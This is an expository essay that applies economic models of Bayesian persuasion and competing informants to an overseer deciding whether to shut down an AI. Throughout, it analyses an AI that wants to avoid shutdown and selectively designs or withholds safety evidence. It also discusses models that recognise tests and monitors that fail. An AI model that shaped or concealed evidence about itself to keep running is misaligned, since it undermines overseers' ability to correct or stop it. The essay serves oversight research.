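# Competing informants as a check on an AI's control of disclosure before a shutdown decision

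## Why would an overseer need a second informant?

An AI system that works for long stretches without supervision still needs an overseer, a person or institution that decides whether it keeps running. That decision depends on whether the AI is safe to leave running, which the overseer cannot observe directly. Much of the overseer's evidence comes from the AI itself. The AI writes the progress reports and chooses many of the tests and the order in which their results arrive, and its visible reasoning is often the best clue to its plans. An AI that benefits from staying on has a reason to shape this evidence. One remedy is a second informant that can tell the overseer what the AI would leave out.

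The belief that rival sources bring out the truth is much older than AI. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) cite this belief as a motive for press freedom and adversarial courts, though they also find that competition can reduce what people learn. They work in a branch of economics that studies "senders", who control information, and a "receiver", who acts on it. AI safety researchers have separately studied shutdown as a game between a human and a machine. No published paper appears to apply the economics of competing senders to the shutdown decision, so combining the two requires some new calculation.

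### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small model that is the usual starting point for analysing shutdown decisions. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The robot aims only to benefit the human, but it does not know U because it does not know exactly what she wants. It can act at once, bypassing her; announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

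As an illustration not taken from any paper, suppose the action is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and −4 with probability 0.3. If the robot acts at once, the average value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, and the human knows U and chooses sensibly, she permits the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 on average.

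Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. Against a rational human, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best move, is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }.

This is never negative, and it is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. With the numbers above, it is the smaller of 0.7 and 1.2. The reasoning matches the standard decision theory result that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker. By waiting, the robot benefits from what the human knows about U.

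The result depends on the human choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who permits the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. At β = 1, the value of waiting in the example falls from 0.7 to about 0.49. As β grows, the human's choice approaches a coin toss, the value of waiting approaches −0.25, and the robot does better to switch itself off. When the action is very probably good, an error-prone human gives the robot a reason to go ahead without asking. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

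The analysis so far assumes that the human knows the value of what she is permitting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave uncertainty about the robot's plans to future work. A human who knows only the odds expects −0.5 from saying yes, so she always says no. Waiting is then worth nothing, because the entire 0.7 came from her knowledge of the facts.

If the robot shares her aims and can talk freely, it can restore the 0.7 by telling her what it knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that limits on communication cause trouble even when the robot shares her aims. An AI with aims of its own is a harder case. It can achieve little once it is off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on, and the overseer's ignorance is useful to it.

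### States, signals and beliefs

From here on, the AI is the sender and the overseer is the receiver. The *state* is whether the AI is safe or unsafe. The overseer's *prior* is her initial probability that it is unsafe, 0.3. Running a safe AI is worth 1 to her, running an unsafe one is worth −4, and shutdown is worth 0. If her probability of "unsafe" is q, the expected value of running the AI is (1 − q) − 4q = 1 − 5q, so she leaves it on only if q is at most 0.2. Her prior is higher than that, so without further information she shuts the AI down.

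A *signal* is any test or report whose result depends on the state. For example, a strict test might flag every unsafe AI and, wrongly, half of the safe ones. It raises a flag in 0.3 + 0.35 = 65% of cases. The probability of "unsafe" is 0.3/0.65, about 0.46, after a flag and 0 after a clean result. These updated probabilities are the overseer's *posteriors*. If she updates correctly, their average, weighted by how often each occurs, equals the prior. With this test she runs the AI in the 35% of cases where the AI passes, which is worth 0.35 to her.

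In an *equilibrium*, no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) sets out what this requires when a sender informs a receiver. After each message, the receiver forms a belief about the state and takes the best action given that belief. The sender chooses the best message given how the receiver will act. For any message the sender actually uses, the receiver's belief must follow from Bayes' rule. In the paper's model, the human is the sender and the robot learns her preferences, whereas here the AI informs the human.

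How much an overseer learns in equilibrium depends heavily on the rules of communication. Suppose the AI prefers to run whatever its state, and can make only claims that carry no penalty and that nobody can check. Economists call this *cheap talk*. If some message led the overseer to leave the AI on, the AI would send that message whether or not it was safe. She would therefore learn nothing from it, and her probability would stay at 0.3. She would shut the AI down, so cheap talk would help neither of them.

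Now suppose the AI holds *verifiable evidence*, which it can withhold but cannot fake. A safe AI produces the evidence and stays on. If the AI is silent, an overseer who knows it has such evidence concludes that it is unsafe, so she learns the state either way. Economists call this *full disclosure*. She runs the AI in exactly the 70% of cases where it is safe, and the arrangement is worth 0.7 to her.

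The remaining possibility is a *committed disclosure rule*. The AI, or whoever built it, fixes in advance what the AI will report in each state and cannot depart from the rule afterwards, and the overseer knows the rule. This overseer gains nothing from such a rule, even though it sounds like the most trustworthy arrangement available.

### What a single AI can achieve

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the theory of committed rules with a story about a prosecutor. A judge thinks that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction either way. He chooses what to investigate but must report the full result honestly. His best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, although she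 knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and understands what the prosecutor is doing.

The same method solves the shutdown example. The AI's rule should report "fine" whenever it is safe, since that costs it nothing. Let x be the share of unsafe cases in which it also reports "fine". After that report the overseer's probability of "unsafe" is

0.3x / (0.7 + 0.3x),

and the AI wants x as large as possible without pushing this above 0.2. Setting the two equal gives x = 7/12, or about 58%. The AI reports "fine", and runs, in 0.7 + 0.3 × 7/12 = 87.5% of cases. In 17.5% of cases it is running and unsafe. In the other 12.5% it reports that it is unsafe and the overseer shuts it down. Her average payoff is 0.7 × 1 − 0.175 × 4, which is 0, just what she would get by shutting the AI down without listening.

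Kamenica and Gentzkow find the answer from a graph of the AI's payoff against the overseer's probability of "unsafe". The payoff is 1 up to 0.2 and 0 above that. Because posteriors must average to the prior, the AI can reach any point on a straight line between two points of this graph. At the prior of 0.3, the best line runs from a payoff of 1 at 0.2 to a payoff of 0 at 1, and it gives the AI an expected payoff of 0.875.

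Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that two features of the example hold much more widely. When the overseer takes the action that the AI likes least, she is certain that it is right, so this AI is never shut down by mistake. When she leaves the AI on, she is only just willing to. The reports don't fool her, because she knows that one in five of the AIs reported "fine" is unsafe, which is the largest share she will accept. The solution assumes that she leaves the AI on when she is indifferent. If she needs a little more persuasion, the AI lies in slightly fewer of the unsafe cases and she gains a little.

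| How the AI informs the overseer | AI runs | AI runs and is unsafe | Worth to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Committed rule of the AI's choosing | 87.5% | 17.5% | 0 |
| Verifiable evidence that the AI is known to hold | 70% | 0% | 0.7 |

In this example, a second informant could be worth at most the gap between 0 and 0.7. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains at least as much from a committed rule as from any other form of communication. So if the overseer reasons correctly, this AI could not keep itself running more than 87.5% of the time by communicating differently.

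Banning lies does not close the gap if the AI still chooses the tests. Its advantage comes from deciding how much anyone finds out, and it can keep that advantage while reporting every result truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a sender who publicly picks a test, sees the result in private and may then conceal it, as long as anything he reports is verifiable. The outcomes are the same as before.

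The overseer could also set a stricter threshold. If she announced that she would run the AI only when the probability that it is unsafe is at most 0.1, the AI's best reply would be to report "fine" in about 26% of unsafe cases, and her payoff would rise from 0 to about 0.39. But the threat is hard to keep. If the AI is unsafe with probability 0.15, she expects to gain 0.25 by leaving it on, yet she has to shut it down to keep her word. An institution with firm rules might do this, but a manager with a deadline probably would not, and an AI that expects her to give way has no reason to reveal more.

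The AI's rule carries information, even though it is worth nothing to this overseer. A more tolerant overseer, who loses only 1 from an unsafe AI, would run the AI by default for an average payoff of 0.4, and the AI's reports would raise that to 0.525. Gentzkow and Kamenica rank signals using the statistician David Blackwell's order. One signal is *more informative* than another if it spreads the posteriors further apart around the same average, which makes it at least as useful to every decision-maker. Full disclosure is more informative than the AI's rule because it splits the posterior of 0.2 into 0 and 1. Many pairs of signals can't be ranked, including the AI's rule and the strict test described earlier. The original overseer gains 0.35 from the test and nothing from the rule, but the tolerant overseer gains only from the rule.

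An overseer can gain nothing from an AI's disclosures even when they cover more than one yes-or-no fact. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a human who must guess a string of bits and an AI whose goal is to have her guess 1 as often as possible. When the bits are independent, the human does no better than she would from the prior alone. When they are correlated, she can get some useful information from the AI, presumably because a message that changes her belief about one bit also changes her beliefs about others. Her score still cannot exceed 3/2 of what the prior alone would give her, and the largest ratio in the paper's examples is 39/31, from a six-bit case.

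### Can a deployed model commit?

A language model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, determine how likely it is to give each possible answer to each input. Once a developer stops changing them, the model has a kind of fixed rule. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) use this reading in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* when they treat releasing a particular version of a model as committing to a way of conversing.

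Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, take the opposite view. They argue that a model speaks after it has seen the relevant facts and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify, so cheap talk describes its situation better. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) in effect replies that training on human ratings rewards text that raters like, so the trained model's whole pattern of answers is already a signal built to persuade. The disagreement is largely about whether the sender is the model, which has committed to nothing when it speaks, or the training process, which has already settled how the model will answer.

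Hasani Balyani and colleagues also ran the experiment. They gave eight models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, a number between 0 and 1 to report to a receiver, and a payoff for getting the receiver to guess too high by a set amount, the bias. At the largest bias, 0.12, the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium reveals only which of two intervals contains the number. The models mostly reported the true number plus the bias, so a receiver could recover the number by subtracting the bias. On a scale where 1 is full revelation, they scored about 0.82, whereas theory predicts 0.18. Instructions to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. The stronger models, at least, could often produce the vaguer messages when given a hint, so inability does not explain their result. The finding is encouraging, but the stakes were points in a prompt, so it is weak evidence about a model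 whose own shutdown is in question.

The theory of committed rules requires that the AI's rule be fixed and that the overseer know it. Fixed weights meet only the first condition. Suppose she believes the AI admits to being unsafe in 42% of unsafe cases, when in fact it never does. She then runs it every time and gets an average payoff of −0.5, which is worse than having no AI.

The natural way to learn the rule is to test the model on many cases where the tester already knows the state and count what it reports. But a fixed rule can depend on more than the state, including whether the model recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, is motivated by the concern that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Better tests can reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) replaced hand-written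 tests with simulations of real use and tracked three measures of test recognition in GPT-5.2. All three came within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use, far closer than with hand-written alignment tests. An overseer can therefore learn something about a model's rule from testing, but she should expect to be somewhat wrong about it, and an error in the AI's favour leaves her worse off than ignorance would.

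### Who could the second informant be?

The cheapest second informant is a monitor model, a separate AI that reads what the first one does. The monitors in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage detection, receive the user's task and a transcript of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, and return a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Other monitors also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. In either case, the material passes through the AI under suspicion. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) list the conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning for hard tasks, the reasoning must be readable and match what the model actually computes, and the monitor must catch the harm and do better than it would from actions alone.

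These conditions are weakening. OpenAI reported a substantial drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which can do many more tasks without writing its reasoning down. A monitor also has to be running to catch anything. Davies and Bearman recount that OpenAI believes its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the monitor was not running at the time.

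An auditor is an outside person or organisation that examines the AI and the company around it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluation organisation METR got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how the companies use and monitor them. In its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) assessed an argument that Anthropic had written. An auditor therefore depends less on what the AI chooses to report and more on what the developer agrees to share, and the developer may have its own reasons to keep a profitable system running.

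The last candidate is a second AI that can investigate the same question independently. If it has comparable ability and access, it may find evidence that the first AI never mentioned. The best-known design is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue about a claim and a human picks the winner. As Collina and colleagues describe it, each AI aims only to win, and the hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

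## Why does an opposed informant bring the facts out?

Suppose the overseer adds an informant that wants the AI shut down whatever state it is in. This informant is no use to her alone, because she shuts the AI down by default and the informant gets what it wants by revealing nothing. The AI alone is no use to her either, because its best committed rule leaves her with an average payoff of 0. Together, they raise her average payoff to 0.7, the most that any information can achieve in this example, even though neither has become more honest.

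An opposed informant brings the facts out because one sender can add to what another has revealed but cannot take any of it away. If the informant's test proves that an AI is unsafe, no further test by the AI can make the overseer unlearn it. Gentzkow and Kamenica build this into their model of competing senders. The senders choose their tests at the same time, before any of them knows the state, and the tests cost nothing. The receiver knows which tests they chose, sees every result and updates by Bayes' rule. The worst a sender can do to the receiver is provide no information.

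Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that a sender in their model cannot drown out the others with useless messages, because the receiver processes everything effortlessly. That assumption fits human overseers imperfectly, and it could fail if an AI produced thousands of pages of logs for them to read.

One response to limited attention is to hear only one sender. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, study senders who publicly commit to disclosure rules and a receiver who then picks one of them to listen to. In their example, a policy is equally likely to be good or bad, and two experts almost certainly want it adopted either way. A policymaker who hears both may decide correctly little more than half the time. If she can hear only one, she always decides correctly, provided each expert has some small chance of sharing her aims. An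 expert she passes over can win her attention by copying the chosen expert's rule and improving it for cases where their own aims match hers.

### What each sender must be able to show

The asymmetry limits what a sender can hide, but competition works reliably only if each sender can also reveal enough. Gentzkow and Kamenica call this condition *Blackwell-connectedness*. An outcome here is a distribution of the overseer's posteriors. Whenever the senders could together produce an outcome more informative than what all but one of them are revealing, the remaining sender must have a test that produces exactly that outcome when added to what the others reveal.

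The condition holds, for example, if the AI and the informant can each publish any number of independent runs of a standard safety test. If the informant has published ten runs and the AI prefers the outcome with fifteen, the AI can add five. The condition would fail if each sender had to publish either no runs or at least two, since a sender could then not add a single run to the other's two. So each sender must be able to stop at any point short of full disclosure, as well as reveal everything. The condition also fails when the informant can test only part of what the AI can show, and competition may then leave the overseer knowing less.

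Gentzkow and Kamenica use the condition to compare competition with collusion. They define the *collusive outcome* as the one that gives the senders the highest combined payoff, and assume it is unique. They show in Proposition 1 that an environment is Blackwell-connected if and only if, whatever the senders want, the collusive outcome is never more informative than an equilibrium outcome. The proposition concerns equilibria in which no sender randomises over its choice of test.

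The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the collusive outcome were more informative than some equilibrium. The senders' combined payoff is higher under collusion, so at least one of them must prefer the collusive outcome. Under the condition, that sender can produce it alone by revealing more. Since it would do so, the supposed equilibrium is not an equilibrium.

For the converse, suppose the condition fails, so that some sender cannot reach some more informative outcome, given what the others are revealing. Suppose also that this sender wants that outcome most and ranks the present one second, while the others don't care. The present outcome is then an equilibrium, because the only sender who cares cannot improve on it. If the senders colluded, they would choose the more informative outcome that this sender prefers.

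Proposition 1 rules out an equilibrium that is less informative than collusion, but the equilibrium and the collusive outcome may be impossible to rank. The proposition is also of little use when the informant is exactly opposed to the AI. The AI's gain is then always the informant's loss, so their combined payoff is the same whatever the overseer learns, and there is no single collusive outcome to compare with the equilibrium.

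The theorem does apply if the AI cares more about running than the informant cares about shutdown. Their combined payoff is then highest under the rule the AI would commit to if it were the only sender, and competition can't produce anything less informative than that rule. But that rule was worth nothing to this overseer, so the guarantee doesn't explain her 0.7.

Proposition 2 comes closer to an answer because it identifies the equilibria themselves. It also requires that all senders have access to the same tests. An outcome is then an equilibrium if and only if no sender would gain from any more informative outcome. If a sender would gain from revealing more, it can do so, and the outcome is not an equilibrium. If no sender would gain, the outcome can be sustained by having every sender run the identical test, so that each one's results duplicate the others'. The overseer then learns the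 same facts even if one sender withdraws. A sender can therefore change the outcome only by adding information, which by assumption would not benefit it.

With two or more senders, full disclosure is always an equilibrium, even if all of them hate it. Once one sender reveals everything, the others gain nothing by holding back. But the existence of this equilibrium is only weak evidence that an overseer will learn the truth, since the senders may settle on a less revealing equilibrium that they all prefer. The overseer therefore needs a case in which full disclosure is the only equilibrium.

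### Which beliefs can survive

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) gives a graphical way to find such cases. In its model, every sender can run any test, including one whose errors line up with those of another sender's test. A test result depends on the state and on a random number between 0 and 1 that all senders can use. The AI's preferred rule could report "fine" for an unsafe AI whenever the number is below 7/12. An informant using the same number could then identify exactly the unsafe cases that this rule lets through. With tests this flexible, the environment is Blackwell-connected, and one can check for equilibrium one belief at a time.

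The check uses the *concave closure* of a sender's payoff. This is the lowest curve that is nowhere below the payoff and never bends upwards. On the earlier graph of the AI's payoff against q, the overseer's probability of "unsafe", it has the shape of a string stretched tight over the top from one end to the other. It runs level at 1 as far as q = 0.2, then slopes straight down to 0 at q = 1, with height (1 − q)/0.8.

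The height of the string at q is the best average payoff the AI can get by giving further information to an overseer who believes q. At the prior of 0.3, this height is the 0.875 found earlier. The AI can gain by revealing more wherever the string is above the graph, but where the two touch, it can do no better than leave her belief unchanged.

Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that, with two or more senders, an outcome is an equilibrium if and only if each sender's payoff equals its concave closure at every belief the outcome produces. One can find the beliefs that meet this condition for each sender separately, without predicting how the senders will respond to one another, and then keep those that meet it for every sender.

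In the shutdown example, give the opposed informant a payoff of 1 when the overseer shuts the AI down and 0 when she leaves it on. Its graph is 0 up to q = 0.2 and 1 above that. Its string rises in a straight line, at height 5q, until it reaches 1 at q = 0.2, and then stays level. These are the values at a few beliefs:

| Overseer's probability of "unsafe" | AI's payoff | AI's closure | Informant's payoff | Informant's closure | Who gains by revealing more |
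|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | nobody |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | informant |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | informant |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 | AI |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | AI |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | nobody |

The AI accepts any belief up to 0.2, and also 1. The informant accepts 0 and anything above 0.2. Only 0 and 1 are acceptable to both, so the overseer always ends up certain, which is where her 0.7 comes from.

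Gentzkow and Kamenica reach the same conclusion when they add a defence attorney to the story of the prosecutor and the judge. The defence attorney alone would reveal nothing, because the judge acquits by default. When the two attorneys compete, full disclosure is the only equilibrium.

The AI's preferred rule keeps the unsafe share of "fine" reports exactly at the overseer's limit of 20%. If the informant then proves that 1% of the safe AIs are safe and reveals nothing about the rest, the unsafe share among the remaining "fine" reports rises to about 20.2%. That exceeds the limit, so the overseer shuts all of those AIs down, and the AI runs in only 0.7% of cases.

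The AI can reply by admitting to 1% of the unsafe cases that it had been presenting as safe. The share falls back to 20%, and the AI runs in 87.3% of cases. The informant can then clear a few more safe AIs, and so on. Both sides choose at once in the model, so this exchange never takes place, but it shows why no outcome short of certainty is stable. Each side also has to help the other, because the informant gets AIs shut down by proving others safe, and the AI stays on by admitting to some of the cases where it is unsafe.

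Opposed interests alone do not guarantee that the facts come out. Suppose the overseer allotted the AI computing time in proportion to her confidence that it is safe, instead of making a yes-or-no decision. The AI's payoff would be 1 − q and the informant's would be q. Both graphs are straight lines, so each string lies flat along its graph and every belief passes the test. Neither side can raise its average payoff by revealing anything, and complete silence is an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica make this point about linear payoffs in general. In the original example, the sharp threshold gives each side something to gain from a little more disclosure. An overseer who makes her response more gradual to be fair to the AI could therefore weaken both senders' reasons to inform her.

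### When the informant runs its own tests

The assumption that senders can match each other's random errors is hard for AI systems to meet. A separate model that runs its own tests will usually make different mistakes, and it may not know which unsafe cases the first AI has let through. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2022) instead study senders whose test results are independent given the state. This environment is not Blackwell-connected, so the earlier theorems do not cover it.

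They assume that the senders' payoffs are zero-sum, so one side gains what the other loses. They prove that with two states, every equilibrium is fully revealing unless the senders are indifferent among all outcomes.

The proof begins with what each side can guarantee itself. In the shutdown example, the informant can reveal everything, which ensures that the AI runs at most 70% of the time. The AI can also reveal everything, which ensures that it runs at least 70% of the time. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, the AI must run exactly 70% of the time in any equilibrium.

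It remains to show that a sender who leaves any doubt gives the other side an opening. This is easiest to follow in odds. The prior odds that the AI is unsafe are 0.3 to 0.7, or 3/7, and the overseer's limit of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1/4. When two tests are independent given the state, each result multiplies the odds by its own factor:

odds after both results = prior odds × factor from the AI's test × factor from the informant's test.

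Suppose the informant uses the strict test described earlier, which flags every unsafe AI and half of the safe ones. A flag then doubles the odds that the AI is unsafe. The AI can allow for this in advance by reporting "fine" whenever it is safe and in 7/24 (about 29%) of the unsafe cases. A "fine" report lowers the odds from 3/7 to 1/8, and a flag raises them only to 1/4, which the overseer will still accept. The AI therefore runs in 0.7 + 0.3 × 7/24 = 78.75% of cases. The informant could have held this to 70% by revealing everything, so the strict test can't be part of an equilibrium.

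The same reply works against any test that has a finite number of possible results and sometimes leaves the overseer unsure. An inconclusive result can raise the odds that the AI is unsafe only so far, so the AI can make its "fine" reports reliable enough to outweigh it. The AI will then run in all the safe cases and some of the unsafe ones. If the AI's reports leave any doubt, the informant can respond similarly by raising an alarm in every unsafe case and in so few of the safe ones that no inconclusive report from the AI outweighs the alarm. In this example, then, both senders reveal everything in every equilibrium.

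Full disclosure is a best reply for both the AI and the informant, but it isn't the only one. Once the informant reveals everything, the AI gets the same payoff from any disclosure rule. The result therefore depends on tests not reducing the payoff of whoever runs them, and even a small reduction could change what the AI and the informant do.

Ravindran and Cui also show that the same conclusions hold if the senders can run some correlated tests as well as every independent one. When the receiver has only two actions and each sender prefers one of them whatever the facts are, rescaling a sender's payoff does not change its choices. The informant can therefore care far less about shutdown than the AI cares about running, as long as it always prefers shutdown.

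Small departures from perfect opposition also do limited harm. As payoffs approach zero-sum, the outcomes of all equilibria approach full disclosure, provided that the limiting payoffs are nonlinear enough. An overseer therefore has some room for error in choosing an informant, though the theorem does not quantify it. Ravindran and Cui recommend that a single receiver who already has some experts and can add one more choose the one who disagrees most with the others.

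The senders do need a wide choice of tests. Ravindran and Cui describe two lobbyists who commission studies of whether a chemical is harmful. Each can choose only how many people the scientists test. If that number has no limit, and full disclosure is available as the limiting case, then for almost all payoffs the politician they are lobbying learns in every equilibrium whether the chemical is harmful. By analogy, an informant with a single noisy safety test could be enough if it can repeat the test without limit and the errors are independent. The result can fail when the senders can choose only from a few crude tests.

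Limits on reporting have a similar effect. *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) studies two senders with exactly opposed interests who track a changing state and can send only a limited number of reports. The sender favoured by the receiver's default sometimes does best by staying silent, because its reports would let the other sender use more of its own reports for news that favours its side. When the favoured sender does report at full capacity, the receiver is strictly better off. An informant that wants shutdown is in a similar position to the favoured sender if the overseer shuts down by default.

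### More than two states

So far we have assumed that the AI is either safe or unsafe. For more than two states, Ravindran and Cui prove that every equilibrium between competing senders is fully revealing if and only if, for each pair of states, some sender's payoff is nonlinear in the receiver's belief when the receiver has ruled out all other states. If every sender's payoff is linear for some pair, no sender gains from helping the receiver tell those two states apart.

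Leaving aside payoffs that happen to tie, a receiver with a finite list of actions learns the state in every equilibrium if and only if her best action is different in each state. When there are more states than actions, some states must share a best action, so she does not learn the state in every equilibrium.

Their example is a politician who must respond to a climate threat that may be low, medium or high. An oil lobbyist wants the weakest possible law, and an environmental lobbyist wants the strongest. If the politician would choose no law for a low threat, a weak law for a medium one and a strong law for a high one, she learns the threat level in every equilibrium. If she would pass the strong law for both medium and high threats, in some equilibria she cannot tell those two apart. She still makes the right decision, because the missing information would not have changed it.

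The same thing can happen in a shutdown decision. Suppose an unsafe AI may be either faulty, causing harm by mistake, or deceptive. The overseer shuts it down in both cases, so neither the AI nor the informant gains anything by revealing which it is. Not knowing doesn't make her decision worse, but the engineers building the next version may badly want to know.

Adding a third action, such as repairing the AI and restarting it, could bring this information out if repair is the best response to a faulty AI. The senders must also disagree about repair. If the AI and the informant are both indifferent between repair and shutdown, the two kinds of unsafe AI can remain indistinguishable.

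Having a single overseer also matters. Ravindran and Cui give an example with three voters, two politicians and two equally likely states. The first voter prefers politician 1 in one state and has a stronger preference for politician 2 in the other. The second voter has the same preferences with the states reversed, and the third always prefers politician 1. Without information, the first two voters elect politician 2. With full information, politician 1 wins in both states, because one of the first two voters always joins the third. The politicians reveal everything in every equilibrium, which leaves a majority of the voters worse off on average than they would be without information. A board that votes on shutdown could have the same problem.

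The theorems also depend on what the senders know. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) considers senders who each see only their own part of the state. Full disclosure can then fail, but the receiver can restore it by committing in advance to a suitable decision rule.

A sender may also know something before it chooses its test, so that the choice itself is revealing. Gentzkow and Kamenica exclude this case. Ravindran and Cui allow private information as long as it never makes a sender certain of the state, and they still find full disclosure in every equilibrium for typical payoffs. A sender can always produce evidence strong enough to outweigh whatever the receiver infers from the choice of test. Their result covers an AI that has a vague idea of its own reliability, but not one that is already certain that it is unsafe.

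## What if the informants can stay silent or lie?

The overseer's 0.7 depended on the AI and the informant choosing their tests in advance and publishing every result. A deployed AI usually already has information and then decides what to mention, and a monitor or auditor can do the same. What the overseer learns then depends on whether she can check their claims and how she interprets their silence.

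### Silence as bad news

If an AI is known to hold verifiable evidence, its silence reveals what it is hiding, as the first section showed, so the overseer needs no second informant. The same reasoning applies when the evidence is a matter of degree. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studies a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can be as vague as he likes but cannot report anything false. The buyer buys more the better she thinks the product is. Milgrom proves that the salesman conceals nothing relevant to her decision in any *sequential equilibrium*, which requires the buyer to act in her own interest after every report, even one she did not expect.

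Suppose there are four equally common kinds of AI, whose test records put the probability that they are unsafe at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The overseer's prior is the average, 0.3. Assume for now that she allots computing time in proportion to her confidence that an AI is safe, so an AI benefits from any fall in her estimate that it is unsafe. If all four stayed silent, she would estimate 0.3 for each, so the AIs at 0 and 0.2 do better by showing their records. Once they do, her estimate for the two that remain silent rises to 0.5. The AI at 0.4 then does better by showing its record too. Only the AI at 0.6 stays silent, and she can infer its record from its silence. Economists call this *unravelling*.

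In Milgrom's shorter proof, the salesman never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full data would, so her estimate is never too low. Her estimates must also be right on average, so they are never too high either.

When both sides committed to disclosure rules in advance, the same proportional allotment allowed them both to stay silent. An AI that picks a test before knowing the result expects good and bad results to cancel out, but an AI that already holds a good record gains by showing it. If the overseer makes a yes-or-no decision instead, unravelling can stop early. She will shut down the AI at 0.4 whether or not it shows its record, so its silence doesn't make her decision worse.

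Unravelling works because the buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming the worst that is consistent with what she hears. This also helps when she can take in only a fixed number of observations. For that case, Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable ones and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. An overseer with time to read only ten of an AI's thousand test results could similarly assume that the other 990 are no better than the worst of the ten she is shown, though she would not learn how much worse they are.

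### When the AI has nothing to show

Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," but an overseer rarely can. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, model this problem in a standard way. Each sender has evidence only with some probability, and a sender without any cannot prove that it has none. A sender with unfavourable evidence can therefore stay silent and look like one with no evidence, so each sender discloses only evidence that is favourable enough.

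In the running example, suppose the AI holds conclusive evidence of its state half the time. A safe AI that has evidence shows it and stays on. All the unsafe AIs and half of the safe ones stay silent. Silence therefore gives the overseer the same information as a flag from the strict test in the first section, so the overseer shuts down the silent AIs and gets 0.35 instead of 0.7. The whole loss comes from shutting down safe AIs that could not prove their safety.

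Proof of safety may not exist, because no collection of transcripts can show that an AI will never sabotage a task. Proof of danger can exist, since a transcript can show that an AI, in fact, sabotaged one. If only proof of danger is available, no AI shows any, and the overseer's probability stays at 0.3 however sceptical she is.

She may also not be sceptical enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, adjusting how much they withheld to how they expected receivers to act. Those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback. Shutdown decisions are probably too rare to provide much feedback.

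The overseer in the running example avoids this mistake only because she shuts the AI down by default. Suppose her prior were 0.15, so that she left the AI on by default, and every AI held proof of its state. A sceptical overseer would shut down the silent AIs and get 0.85. An overseer who treated silence as no news would leave every AI on and get 0.25.

### Competition in place of scepticism

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask whether competition can make up for a trusting decision-maker. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise their central point as follows: if in each state some sender wants that state known, full revelation is the only equilibrium. The shutdown example meets this condition, because the AI wants the overseer to know when it is safe and the informant wants her to know when it is not. If she were about to make a mistake, one of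 them would lose by it and could correct her with proof. The informant would expose every unsafe AI even to the trusting overseer with a prior of 0.15, and she too would get 0.85.

Milgrom and Roberts find that one interested party may be enough to inform a decision-maker who reasons strategically, knows which variables matter and knows what the party wants. If she lacks this sophistication or knowledge, competition between parties is not generally enough. But if their interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove her need for sophistication and knowledge. Whichever party benefits from the truth must then know it and be able to prove it.

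Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, model parties who speak in turn to a decision-maker. They find that the decision-maker can reach the right conclusion with surprisingly little proof, even when it knows only that the parties' preferences conflict.

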